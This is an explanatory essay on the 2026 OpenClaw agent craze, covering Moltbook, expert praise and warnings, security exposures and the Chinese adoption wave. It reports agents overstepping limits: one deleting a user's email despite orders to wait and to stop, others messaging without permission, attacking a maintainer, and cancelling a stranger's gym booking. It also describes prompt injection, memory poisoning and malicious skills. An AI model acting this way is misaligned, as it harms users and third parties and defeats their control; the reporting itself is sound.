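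The technology journalist Casey Newton described how he came to use the agent in Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*. He read an enthusiastic article by Federico Viticci of the website MacStories, then watched YouTube creators, one of whom promised a "24/7 AI employee". On Saturday 24 January he installed the agent on his MacBook, and within about ten minutes he had connected an email account, his calendar and several apps for notes and tasks. He spent the week trying to get it to produce a personalised morning briefing, then uninstalled it because of how the briefing broke.

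Viticci had also followed other people's example. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes him as saying that he kept seeing people he followed mention the agent and eventually "gave in to peer pressure". Viticci installed it on a new Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and told his readers that this was not his main work machine. Newton seems to have picked up the enthusiasm but not the precaution, since he installed the agent on a laptop.

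### A social network for agents

Moltbook launched on 27 January, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed computers. The site looked like the discussion forum Reddit, but only agents were supposed to post, while people watched. An owner joined by sending their agent a link to a page of instructions, which the agent followed. One was to fetch more instructions from the site about every four hours and follow those too. Willison pointed out that owners were therefore relying on the site's operator to stay honest and on nobody else breaking in.

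Some of the posts were useful, such as one agent's account of how it learned to operate an Android phone. Others discussed whether agents were conscious, or called for a private language that humans could not read. Willison told the *New York Times* that most of the content was "complete slop", with agents acting out the science fiction in their training data. People could also write posts themselves, and Landymore notes in *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans* that some of the most popular screenshots were fake.

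Moltbook's home page sent visitors who had no agent to OpenClaw's website. Even praise for Moltbook that didn't mention OpenClaw could therefore have led people to install it.

### Karpathy's two posts

Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails* reproduces Karpathy's first post, dated 30 January, in which he called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". A takeoff here is a period when AI improves so fast that people struggle to keep up.

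*Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (Jason Ma, 2026) dates the second post to late the same Friday. People had accused Karpathy of overhyping the site, and he now called it a "dumpster fire" full of spam, scams and fake posts. He wrote that he "definitely" did not recommend running such software on a personal computer because it put the machine and its owner's private data at high risk. He had tried it only in an isolated computing environment, and *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying "even then I was scared".

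Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy had "later backtracked", and Landymore described him as walking back his remarks, but both descriptions overstate the change. The first post was about how remarkable Moltbook was and the second was mostly about whether it was safe to take part, so he could consistently believe both. He conceded that he might be overhyping what people could see on the site that day. But he stood by his excitement about large networks of agents in principle, and said that nobody had ever connected so many capable ones, each with its own data and tools. The second post also added safety advice, and anyone who saw only the first would not have known that he had isolated his own agent.

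Karpathy's next long post, around 20 February, took a similar position. He had bought a Mac mini to experiment with "Claws", his name for OpenClaw-like agents in general. He loved the concept but was "a bit sus'd" (suspicious) about running OpenClaw itself. He was more interested in a rival called NanoClaw because its core was only about 4,000 lines of code, which he could understand and check, and because it ran everything in containers, which wall a program off from the rest of the computer. His enthusiasm was fairly new, since Willison (2026) also records him saying in October 2025 that agents able to work like employees were about a decade away.

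### Willison, Marcus and the documentation

In an article also published on 30 January, Willison called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet and said the value people were getting by "throwing caution to the wind" was hard to ignore. For example, one agent had negotiated with several car dealers by email and bought its owner a car. In the same article, he named this kind of software as his pick for the field's "Challenger disaster", after the space shuttle that exploded in 1986. Engineers had grown used to a fault in the shuttle's boosters because earlier flights had survived it. Willison expected agent users to keep taking bigger risks in the same way until something terrible happened.

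Willison noted that some people bought a separate Mac mini so that the agent couldn't wreck their main computer, but then connected it to their real email. That protects the computer but not the email. He wrote that he had not been "brave enough" to install OpenClaw himself, but by 1 February, two days later, he was running it in a container on his Mac. This is hard to interpret, because he took a precaution that many people skipped, but his own warning evidently did not deter him for long.

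Marcus said more simply that anyone who cared about device security or data privacy should not use OpenClaw. He argued that language models make errors that are hard to predict and sometimes hard to notice, and that attackers can trick them through prompt injection. He also quoted the security researcher Nathan Hamiel, who said that the agent acts as its owner, so the protections that operating systems and browsers use to isolate applications from one another don't stop it. Marcus agreed that OpenClaw and Moltbook were interesting, but his subtitle was "Not everything that is interesting is a good idea", a distinction that readers of Karpathy's first post would have needed.

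Readers could have found earlier warnings. On 29 January, the day before Karpathy praised the agent, the security company Palo Alto Networks said the agent might signal the next AI security crisis. One of its concerns was that an attacker could plant harmless-looking fragments in the agent's long-term memory that would only later combine into an instruction.

The project's documentation also warned owners not to put their agent directly on the public internet, and told those who wanted to reach it from elsewhere to use an encrypted connection. By 31 January Censys had found 21,639 agents that were directly reachable, although most asked for an access code. Some of their owners may have ignored the advice. Others may have exposed their agents just by accepting the default settings, if Techzine is right that these opened OpenClaw to every network, including the internet. Censys states that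 by default OpenClaw accepted connections only from the machine it ran on.

### The Moltbook data exposure

Researchers at the security firm Wiz soon found that outsiders could read and change everything in Moltbook's database, including 1.5 million access keys for agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents (*Hacking Moltbook*). Some messages contained working credentials for other services. The researchers confirmed that they could edit live posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions for visiting agents to read. Moltbook's creators fixed the problem quickly after Wiz told them.

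Isolating their computer would not have protected an owner from this, because the keys and messages were on somebody else's website. The people praising Moltbook could not have seen the fault by reading the posts.

Wiz also found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site advertised, an average of about 88 each. Nothing limited how many accounts one person could open, and security researcher Gal Nagli created more than 400,000. Karpathy had cited 150,000 connected agents as the reason the site was unprecedented. The count did not measure how many people had joined or how many accounts belonged to working agents.

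### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue works on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta. In February she asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she approved, but it began deleting email anyway. Over about three minutes she sent it messages from her phone, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini to stop it.

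Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. Yue's screenshot shows a command to bin everything older than 15 February except emails on a keep list, so some mail probably survived.

As a precaution, Yue had first tried the same job for weeks on a small test inbox, where it worked well. Her real inbox was far larger and held more text than the model could handle at once. When this happens, OpenClaw replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Yue's instruction to wait for approval was in the earlier part, and the summary left it out.

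More tests on the same inbox would not have revealed this failure, because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Errors also accumulate over longer jobs. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95 per cent accuracy on individual steps becomes chaotic over twenty of them. If the errors are independent, the system completes all twenty steps without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time.

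The main weakness in Yue's setup was that she relied on an instruction in the conversation as a safeguard. Permission to read mail but not delete it would have protected her inbox even if the model lost that instruction. Running the agent on a Mac mini protected her other computers, but the agent could reach her email account from anywhere.

Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", and Goldman presents it as overconfidence. It shows that someone who works on AI safety can trust an agent too much. But Yue said her trust came from weeks of using the agent successfully, so the incident is poor evidence about the effect of other people's praise. It is also a single case, and it probably became famous because of Yue's job. Karpathy and Willison both isolated the agents they ran, though isolation alone would not have saved Yue's email.

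### What users say about access and precautions

Two studies of public posts show more broadly what ordinary users did. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that used one of the agent's names. A language model picked out first-person accounts of using the agent, then labelled what mattered to each writer, which part of the agent was involved and whether the writer got what they wanted. This left 73,093 posts. Six people checked the labels on a sample of 400 and mostly agreed with them, though the model was less reliable on some rarer categories.

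In 72 per cent of the posts, people wrote mainly about whether the agent worked, what it could do on its own or what it cost. About 8 per cent dealt mainly with what the agent could access, and roughly 3 per cent with approval steps or other points where a person could intervene.

One of the researchers closely read 240 excerpts to learn how people described the agent's independence and its risks. Users who valued its independence commonly kept giving it more access. One was arranging a phone number for the agent and a debit card "with access to capital". Users who worried about risk usually described settling the agent's access during installation, by choosing which files, accounts and networks to connect. One ran the agent on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Another let it prepare messages under the rule that "nothing sends without a human".

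People were happiest with checks before or after a job and disliked questions in the middle of one. One Mac mini owner asked how to stop the agent from requesting permission for things they had already told it to do. The writer's main concern was satisfied in 68 per cent of posts about whether a task got done, compared with 29 per cent of posts about the work of supervising the agent. So users may loosen their controls simply because supervision is tiresome, whatever experts have told them to expect.

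The study doesn't give the share of users who connected their email or bank accounts. People who post on Reddit may not be typical, and one person can write many of the posts. The data also start on 31 January, the day after Karpathy's two posts, so they can't show whether people became more or less careful after reading what he wrote.

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July for security concerns. They filtered the posts with two language models, checked the results by hand, and kept 162 that described a concrete concern, fewer than one in 150. They also examined 180 security reports on GitHub, where developers share the program's code. Problems with access, such as weak logins or overly broad permissions, made up 35 per cent of the weaknesses they identified. One user complained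 that the agent had started sending Discord and Instagram messages without permission.

Replies to the 162 posts contained 543 suggested precautions:

| Precaution | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can access | 27% |
| Isolate it from the rest of the computer | 17% |
| Monitor and record what it does | 14% |
| Check add-ons before trusting them | 12% |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% |
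| Require human approval | 10% |
| Restrict network connections | 10% |

Some of the advice was practical, such as one commenter's suggestion to give the agent its own GitHub login that could only propose changes to code. But the study did not measure how many people followed the advice. The small number of security posts is also ambiguous, because people with a safe setup have little reason to write about it.

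### Did Karpathy's praise cause the surge?

GitHub users can star a project to show interest with one click, without installing anything, so stars are a weak measure of adoption. However, people recorded the counts on known dates. The table lists them with some other signs of demand.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Best Buy has sold out of Mac minis in San Francisco | Platformer |
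| 27 January | Shares in Cloudflare, whose network many owners used to reach their agents, rise 14% | Jason Ma |
| 30 January | 114,000 stars; Karpathy posts his praise and his warning | Willison |
| 31 January | 21,639 agents exposed online, up from about 1,000 less than a week before | Censys |
| 15 February | 196,000 stars | Willison |
| 3 March | 250,829 stars, the most of any software project on GitHub | Li and colleagues |
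| 24 March | 335,000 stars, after a wave of adoption in China | Li and colleagues |
| Late April | More than 360,000 stars | Li and colleagues |
| August | More than 370,000 stars | Ma and colleagues |

Karpathy's praise can't have started the surge, because it was already well under way. Newton had installed the agent, given it his email and written about uninstalling it before Karpathy posted anything about Moltbook.

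Willison's count of 114,000 stars on 30 January suggests that much of OpenClaw's viral growth had already happened by then. Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* quotes Steinberger giving a similar figure of over 100,000 stars, along with two million visitors in a single week. Li and colleagues instead date the start of the growth to 29 January and count 60,000 new stars in the four days to 2 February. Their timeline would put Karpathy's post near the beginning of the surge and make it look much more important.

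The praise may still have added to the surge. Li and colleagues report a peak of about 17,000 stars a day in the 48 hours after the final name change, a period that includes the day of Karpathy's posts. But the new name, Moltbook's first week and heavy press coverage all fell in the same few days, which makes their effects hard to separate. The same difficulty arose in mid-February, when shares in Raspberry Pi, which makes cheap small computers, jumped. The *Telegraph* credited excitement about OpenClaw, while Reuters also pointed to the company's chief executive buying shares.

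The effect of the warning is even harder to isolate, because it came within a day of the praise and daily figures can't separate the two. OpenClaw gained another 82,000 stars between 30 January and 15 February, or about 5,100 a day, so the warning did not end interest in the project. It may have slowed the growth, but interest in viral projects usually fades anyway, and nobody knows how fast it would have faded without the warning.

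The number of exposed agents is a better measure of owners' care than stars, and it seems to have risen after the warnings. Techzine reported more than 40,000, and Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reported more than 135,000 on 12 February. But other counts published the same day were much lower, so much of the increase must reflect how people counted. There is also no reliable total for all OpenClaw installations, so the share of owners who left their agents exposed could have risen or fallen. Most of the agents Techzine described were running old versions, although a release on 29 January had fixed several serious flaws. Their owners may have been careless, or may have tried the agent once and forgotten to switch it off.

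Both praise and warnings plausibly affect whether people plan to use OpenClaw. In *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026), a survey study, people who thought OpenClaw was intelligent and better than the alternatives had more favourable attitudes and a stronger intention to use it. Those who worried about privacy and risk distrusted it more and had a weaker intention to use it. An expert could influence any of these perceptions, but the survey measured what people intended, not whether they installed OpenClaw or how they protected it.

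Newton's account is the clearest evidence that one person's praise led another to install OpenClaw. In that case, the praise came from a technology writer and some YouTube creators who described using the agent every day, which is probably more persuasive to a would-be user than a researcher marvelling at a website. Two journalists are a tiny sample, and both try new software for a living. But if their experience is at all typical, a study of expert influence that covered only famous AI researchers would miss many of the people whose advice users took.

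### AutoGPT and what lasted

An earlier agent, AutoGPT, had a similar surge soon after its release in March 2023. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), which compares 15 open-source agent projects, reports that AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, after which its growth fell sharply. In May, Marcus warned the US Senate that AutoGPT's security consequences were hard to predict. By his account, though, it failed because it performed poorly. It got stuck in loops, produced false information and ran up large bills, and most people had forgotten it by the end of the year.

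AutoGPT's failures probably limited the harm it could do, because people gave up on it before trusting it with much. OpenClaw worked well enough for many people to keep using it. Marcus had expected it to have only slightly more staying power than AutoGPT, but it has had considerably more. Steinberger announced on 15 February that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation. By late April, the project had more than 1,800 contributors.

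OpenClaw's users can extend it with "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes programs that anyone can publish. *After the Party* (2026) counted 65,175 skills in June, with 62 million downloads in total. The most popular tenth accounted for 47 per cent of downloads, and half of all skills had 515 or fewer. An early audit by Koi Security had found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and later reports raised the number of malicious skills to 1,184. A user who had accepted an expert's view of OpenClaw in January might therefore have been running a quite different system by the summer, depending on which skills they had added.

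Some of the harm has fallen on people who never installed the agent. In February an account apparently running on OpenClaw published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular charting program, after he rejected its proposed change to the code. Willison thought an agent could well have done this by itself, but noted that its owner could also have told it to. In August Willison recorded another case. An OpenClaw agent found that an Australian gym's booking system let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tried this on the first person on a waiting list, then reported that its owner had moved up from fourth place to third.

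## What happened when OpenClaw reached the general public in China?

In March 2026 OpenClaw became a craze in China, where people called running an agent "raising a lobster" after the program's red lobster logo. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) describes nearly 1,000 people queuing on a Friday afternoon outside the Shenzhen headquarters of Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. Engineers from Tencent's cloud business installed the agent for students, retirees and office workers. People were soon queuing for the same service at the search company Baidu in Beijing. *Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a Beijing rooftop bar packed on a Saturday night with people who had brought laptops to learn about OpenClaw. Li and colleagues report that web traffic from China rose 1,436 per cent from February to March.

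Unlike Karpathy when he praised Moltbook, the companies that helped people install the agent had a financial stake in its use. Within about a month, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu had adopted OpenClaw or a version of it in their cloud businesses. Model companies usually charge by the token, a small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, an agent can need five to thirty times as many tokens for a task as a chatbot conversation does. The AI company Zhipu held an event to teach people to use OpenClaw, and in mid-March it raised token prices by 20 per cent on a model it had tuned for the agent.

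### Who joined in, and why

Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) includes interviews with people at the Zhipu event. Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker, hoped an agent would organise his knowledge of the industry better than a chatbot could. Bai Yiyun wanted to start a side business in retirement. She had heard of people using OpenClaw to pick stocks, buy lottery tickets or open online shops, but didn't know if any of them had made a profit. A Baidu engineer said that OpenClaw had come to dominate the parents' group chats for his daughter's primary school class, and that the girl had asked for a lobster too.

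Other people used OpenClaw for work. Small businesses had agents reply to takeaway customers or translate livestreams. Some founders wanted a "one-person company", in which agents do the work of employees. *OpenClaw AI mania in China* describes firms with no staff or office, whose agents handle sales, customer service and technical support. One paid installer said most clients worked in film, media, finance or technology. The craze reached well beyond programmers, but many of those who paid for help were professionals who wanted it for a particular task.

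Fear of being left behind also seems to have pushed people to install OpenClaw. The blogger Yuan Guoxing wrote that people who installed it worried about affording it, while people who didn't worried about falling behind. Influencers told their followers to join before it was too late, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026), and state media eventually tried to calm people who thought they would lose their place in the job market without an agent. Steinberger, OpenClaw's developer, told Bloomberg that at many Chinese companies "you might get fired if you don't use OpenClaw". That is only his impression, but a worker who believed it would have a reason to install the agent even without expecting it to be any good.

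*China's OpenClaw craze*, a commentary from the Shanghai university SUFE, suggests that most individuals were experimenting, having fun or joining in with something new. It gives no figures, and the interviews come mostly from events that attracted people who were already interested. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of users about their reasons.

The influence of endorsements is harder to assess. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called OpenClaw "the next ChatGPT" in mid-March, after people had already queued at Tencent and Baidu. Local governments and technology companies had backed it earlier, and an engineer installing a program for someone is a stronger endorsement than a post about it. Still, none of the users quoted by Reuters said that an expert, a company or an official had persuaded them.

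### Paying a stranger to install it

OpenClaw is free, but setting it up meant typing commands and getting a key, a kind of password that lets the agent use a model at the owner's expense. People soon began charging to install it for others. Frank, writing for PANews, gives typical prices of 100 to 300 yuan for remote installation and 400 to 1,000 yuan for a home visit, and reports that daily trade rose 150 per cent at one point. One programmer in Beijing turned a side job into a business with more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks. That is the largest reported case, so it is weak evidence of what a typical installer earned.

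City News Service's *AI agent tool goes viral in China* describes a customer in Beijing who paid 499 yuan (about $72) to have OpenClaw installed at home. The price included a month of tokens and links to GitHub and Feishu, a workplace app for messages and documents. The installer had worked in internet operations but had no technical background. They started after seeing other people offer the service online, and were getting several orders a day.

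Frank thinks customers paid to avoid about 30 minutes of trouble, but installation is also when someone sets the agent's permissions. The installer may choose which folders it can open, which accounts it can use and whether other computers can reach it over the internet. The more cautious Reddit users made these choices themselves. A customer who pays an installer may never see a list of the agent's permissions, which could include reading their work messages. It would then be hard for them to narrow those permissions or tell whether the agent was doing something it shouldn't. The installer may also have seen passwords and keys that the customer never thinks to change.

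*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users (2026)* describes a flaw that could expose users who had done little wrong. OpenClaw would connect to an address contained in a web link without asking the user. An attacker could use this to obtain an access token (a digital pass, unrelated to the tokens used to bill for AI models), take over the agent and run programs on the owner's computer. Users who had only watched an installer set up OpenClaw might have been less likely to know to look for updates than those who had installed it themselves, and might not have known that the program could accept connections at all.

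A good installer could set up an agent more safely than a beginner would. Tencent's engineers presumably knew more about security than most people in the queue, and an independent installer could put the agent on a spare computer with very few permissions. But customers can see immediately whether the agent answers a message and can't easily tell whether it is secure. An installer who takes several orders a day has little reason to spend an extra hour on security the customer won't notice, especially if it limits what the agent can do.

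### Subsidies and warnings

Local governments offered money to encourage the craze. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to one-person companies, and the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for using OpenClaw to make advances in robotics and industry. According to the SUFE commentary, Longgang had ten "lobster policies" and Wuxi's high-tech zone had twelve, including computing subsidies of up to 4 million and 5 million yuan respectively. Reuters puts the largest local subsidies for one-person companies at 20 million yuan a year. These are upper limits, and the reports don't include how much any government paid out.

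The money was for companies and developers, so a retiree experimenting at home would not have received it. But news of the grants may have made the agent look respectable, an effect van Lente calls legitimacy. The policies also fitted a national programme, AI Plus, that encourages every part of the economy to use AI.

National bodies soon issued warnings. On the evening of 10 March, China's computer emergency response team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", as Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*. The team noted that the major Chinese cloud platforms all offered one-click installation. According to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026), it also warned that attackers could take control of the agent and steal passwords, and that people could lose data through accidental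 deletion or malicious plug-ins.

Three days later, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that OpenClaw accepted connections from any outside address by default. This matches Techzine's account of the settings but contradicts Censys's. *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the centre told users to keep the agent on a local network and let it run only commands from an approved list.

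Bloomberg reported on 11 March that government agencies and state-owned companies had received warnings against installing OpenClaw on work devices. By 19 March, according to Reuters, a growing number of agencies, brokerages and universities had banned employees from installing it. A commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on the government to maintain a "safety bottom line".

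Li Hongxue, who works on data security at a finance company, told Reuters that the local support and central warnings felt "contradictory". They were compatible in principle, since a government can pay start-ups to build products with an agent, ban it from its own computers and tell everyone else to use it carefully. The official warnings mostly explained how to use OpenClaw more safely and did not tell the public to stop using it. Rui Ma, who writes a newsletter about Chinese technology, thought that Beijing wanted companies to commercialise AI quickly but in a form it could control.

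China Services Info's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* reports that the emergency response team and an industry association published fuller guidance on 22 March, which advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on dedicated devices. The advice came about two weeks after Tencent's engineers had installed it on people's laptops, so those people had to undo the installation to follow it. The shopping site Tmall reported a 40 per cent rise in computer sales in March as people bought separate machines for their agents. A separate machine can protect private files, but many buyers may have wanted one only so that it could stay on all day.

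In early May, three national bodies jointly published guidance that encouraged the safe use of agents and described nineteen areas where organisations could apply them. By then the government supported agents in general, with conditions.

### How much of OpenClaw was in China?

Estimates of China's share of OpenClaw systems range from about a tenth to more than half. Zhao reports a count by the Ministry of Public Security's centre. The American security company SecurityScorecard found nearly twice as many active systems in China as in the United States. In *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*, Cao and Jiang cite a cybersecurity expert who put the share at 40 per cent. The highest figure comes from a public list that fanweixiao describes in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, which is a weak source because it also advertises a security product.

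| Count reported by | Systems in China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao, 13 March | About 23,000 | More than 200,000 worldwide, so about 11% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, mid-March | 85,000 | 48,900 in the United States |
| Cao and Jiang, March | No number given | 40% of the world total |
| fanweixiao, undated | 345,097 | 605,904 worldwide, so 57% |

The first two counts are from about the same time, but one includes nearly four times as many systems in China as the other. Such counts usually come from scanning the internet for machines that respond as OpenClaw would. A laptop behind a home router normally doesn't respond, so a scan would miss many of the computers from the queues. But it would include a rented server that someone had set up and forgotten. As longform.social points out, an owner can remove a machine from the count by closing one connection while leaving its other weaknesses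 in place.

None of these figures is therefore a count of Chinese users, but they do suggest that OpenClaw was popular in China before the public craze. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that in February most exposed systems already appeared to be in China, followed by the United States and Singapore. Developers had probably installed many of them.

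### Why people removed it

Advertisements for paid removal appeared within days of the first queues. City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026) describes an "exodus" of disappointed users and quotes 299 yuan for a home visit. "Uninstall OpenClaw" was soon a trending search on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. But Cao and Jiang report sales for only one seller, who had completed just over ten transactions. The advertisements and the trending search don't show how many people paid for removal, since sellers can advertise without having customers and people may search because they find the story funny.

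That seller's ten or so removals aren't comparable with the Beijing installer's 7,000 orders. The installer had a large business and several weeks to build it, and removing a program is usually easier than setting one up. Most people who lost interest presumably deleted OpenClaw themselves or just stopped opening it, so paid removals, though very visible, can't show how many people gave up.

Removal services could also give customers a false sense of security. One advertisement promised a clean removal with "no residual files", but deleting files doesn't revoke account access or make a stolen key safe again. Hiring someone to remove the software also means letting a second stranger use the computer.

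City News Service names cost as the main reason for removals. 环球网, a Chinese news site, reports that a moderate user spends tens of yuan a day on tokens. At 30 yuan a day, a month would cost 900 yuan, nearly twice the price of a typical home installation. Yuan Guoxing estimated that 30 to 80 yuan a month would barely cover running an agent on a cheap Chinese model, and that the best models could cost hundreds of yuan a day. The first bill may have surprised people who had expected a free assistant.

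Poor results made the cost harder to accept. Many people would tolerate a slow agent if it were free, or an expensive one if it did hours of work for them. In a post called "Goodbye OpenClaw" on the social media site Rednote, one user complained that ordinary people were spending tens or hundreds of yuan and might get only "a pile of useless data". At a Baidu event, an agent took almost two minutes to prepare a coffee order for payment.

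The official alert of 10 March can't have prompted the first removal services, because the financial news service Cailian Press reported on them the same day and the alert came out that evening. Earlier warnings may have had some effect. Users also reported agents that deleted documents or failed to follow instructions, and those who had lost files already knew the danger without an official warning.

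Cost and security sometimes overlapped as reasons. Three days after installing OpenClaw, a programmer in Shenzhen woke up to a bill for 12,000 yuan because somebody had stolen and used the programmer's key. City News Service uses the case to illustrate the cost of tokens, but the cause was a security failure.

Most individuals who removed OpenClaw early probably did so because it cost too much or disappointed them, although the evidence is largely anecdotal. The warnings had their clearest effect on organisations, which could ban the program. Global Voices reports that the warnings also led many individuals to switch to Chinese companies' versions, which people thought were safer or easier to control, but it gives no numbers.

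### What people used after March

Interest in OpenClaw itself fell sharply. *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅, reports that weekly downloads from npm, a library of software packages, passed 1.5 million in mid-March but had returned to their pre-craze level by the end of August. Visits to the project's GitHub page dropped from a peak of about 28.8 million to under 10 million, and new stars fell from about 5,900 a day in February and March to about 800 a week.

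These figures are worldwide, and downloads include updates as well as new installations. OpenClaw had released 106 stable versions in 230 days, then went almost seven weeks without one before a large update on 31 August. Existing users had much less to download in those weeks, so the number of users may have fallen less than the number of downloads.

快科技's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026) reports that Google searches for OpenClaw peaked in March, fell steeply in April and were close to zero by July. China blocks Google, so this is a poor measure of interest there. But Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) also describes the craze as over, and attributes this to the difficulty of using the software and the cost of tokens. It reports that by September the United States had more OpenClaw systems than China.

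The Chinese companies' first versions of OpenClaw did not keep the craze going either. According to QuestMobile, a research company, Claw-type products averaged only 600,000 to 700,000 monthly users from April to June. In *千问办公多端月活第一背后*, 徐 and 周 (2026) say this was because people had no reason to open a general-purpose agent every day, using a separate app was inconvenient, and giving the agent broad access was risky. They don't make clear whether the user figure is a total or an average for each product. An average seems more likely, because 水浑报告番国志's *2026年AI平台发展研究报告* (2026) gives Tencent's QClaw 2.26 million monthly users on personal computers in July and Alibaba's JVS Claw only 57,000.

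Tencent launched WorkBuddy, an agent for office work, during the craze, and it had 6.58 million monthly users on computers in July. QuestMobile counted between 102 and 107 million monthly users of office AI products from January to July, and 193 million in October. 财闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) gives October figures of 46.7 million for Alibaba's Qwen Office, 36.7 million for WorkBuddy and 19.3 million for ByteDance's Doubao Work.

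The 193 million users must include people using AI for simpler jobs such as writing reports, not just those using agents like OpenClaw, because the group already had more than 100 million users in January, before the public craze. The total also seems to add about 110 million phone users to 82 million computer users, which would count people twice if they used both. Growth sped up in August, when Alibaba opened Qwen Office for public testing and ByteDance launched Doubao Work. Both are available inside workplace apps that millions of people already had.

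Some former OpenClaw users probably moved to these products, but the published figures don't track individuals. The craze may have had a larger indirect effect. 徐 and 周 write that it gave many business leaders their first clear sign that an agent could complete a complex job from start to finish. Sun Zhenya, an analyst at the research company IDC, told their publication that it had strongly encouraged companies to adopt agents. If so, companies still believed they needed agents after most of the excitement about OpenClaw had faded.

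The office products also change who decides what an agent can access. Doubao Work follows the permissions a company has set in Feishu and keeps records that the company can check. Qwen Office records changes to shared work and lets people restore earlier versions. These are improvements on having a paid stranger choose the settings. But Alibaba is working with the business software companies SAP and Salesforce so that its agents can use company data, including customer records. A mistake with that data could affect many more people than a mistake on a retiree's laptop. 徐 and 周 give no figures on how often the office agents make mistakes.

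## Do high expectations make people less careful with AI?

Many people expected a lot of OpenClaw, but their posts and downloads can't show whether those expectations made them careless. Experiments can help, because researchers can describe the same system differently to different people and compare how they use it.

People with high expectations might rate a system more highly, rely on it more or take more risks with it. These effects may not occur together. For example, someone who thinks an agent is brilliant may still read every email it drafts before sending it. The experiments show fairly well that the way a system is described changes how highly people rate it. There is much less evidence about reliance, and very little about risk-taking.

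### Ratings before and after use

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 American online workers each use one of six language models. The six were a weak, a middling and a strong model from both OpenAI's GPT family and Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each person read a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants. Another third read about a stronger model than the one they would use, such as GPT-5 when they would get GPT-3.5, and the rest read about a weaker one.

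The participants then rated the model before using it:

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The differences between the overstated and understated groups were statistically significant but small. Overstatement raised the intelligence rating by only 0.13 points compared with an accurate description, perhaps because a third of the accurate pages also described a top model. The page affected frequent chatbot users about as much as everyone else.

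Everyone then used their model to recreate a target image, write a message applying for a sales job, and make up funny phrases to fit sets of letters. Afterwards the overstated group lowered its ratings and the understated group raised them, but the gap did not fully close.

This result is more striking because the overstated group had worse models. Two-thirds of its members used the weakest model in a family, while two-thirds of the understated group used the strongest. If people had rated only the performance they saw, the understated group should have given higher ratings.

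### Why experience did not close the gap

The quality of people's work did not predict how their ratings of the model changed. If they were judging the model by its results, better work should have led to better ratings. Ratings rose, unsurprisingly, among people who said the model had met or exceeded their expectations, and also among those who came to feel more capable of doing the tasks with it.

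One likely reason is that the tasks gave people little to judge by. A request for a funny phrase has no correct answer, and each person used only one model, so they had no other model to compare it with. They seem to have started from what they read on the page and adjusted from there.

Suppose people give the description as much weight as six tasks' worth of experience. After three tasks, their opinions would be two-thirds description and one-third experience, so two groups given different descriptions would still be two-thirds as far apart as when they began, even if their experiences were identical. After 54 tasks, a tenth of the gap would remain. Longer use should therefore narrow the gap if users can tell good results from bad, but the experiment lasted only one session and can't confirm this.

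Noisy grading may also partly explain why no link appeared between quality and ratings, since it would hide a weak one. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores agreed only loosely with those of human judges, who agreed no better with one another.

### Expecting help from an AI that does nothing

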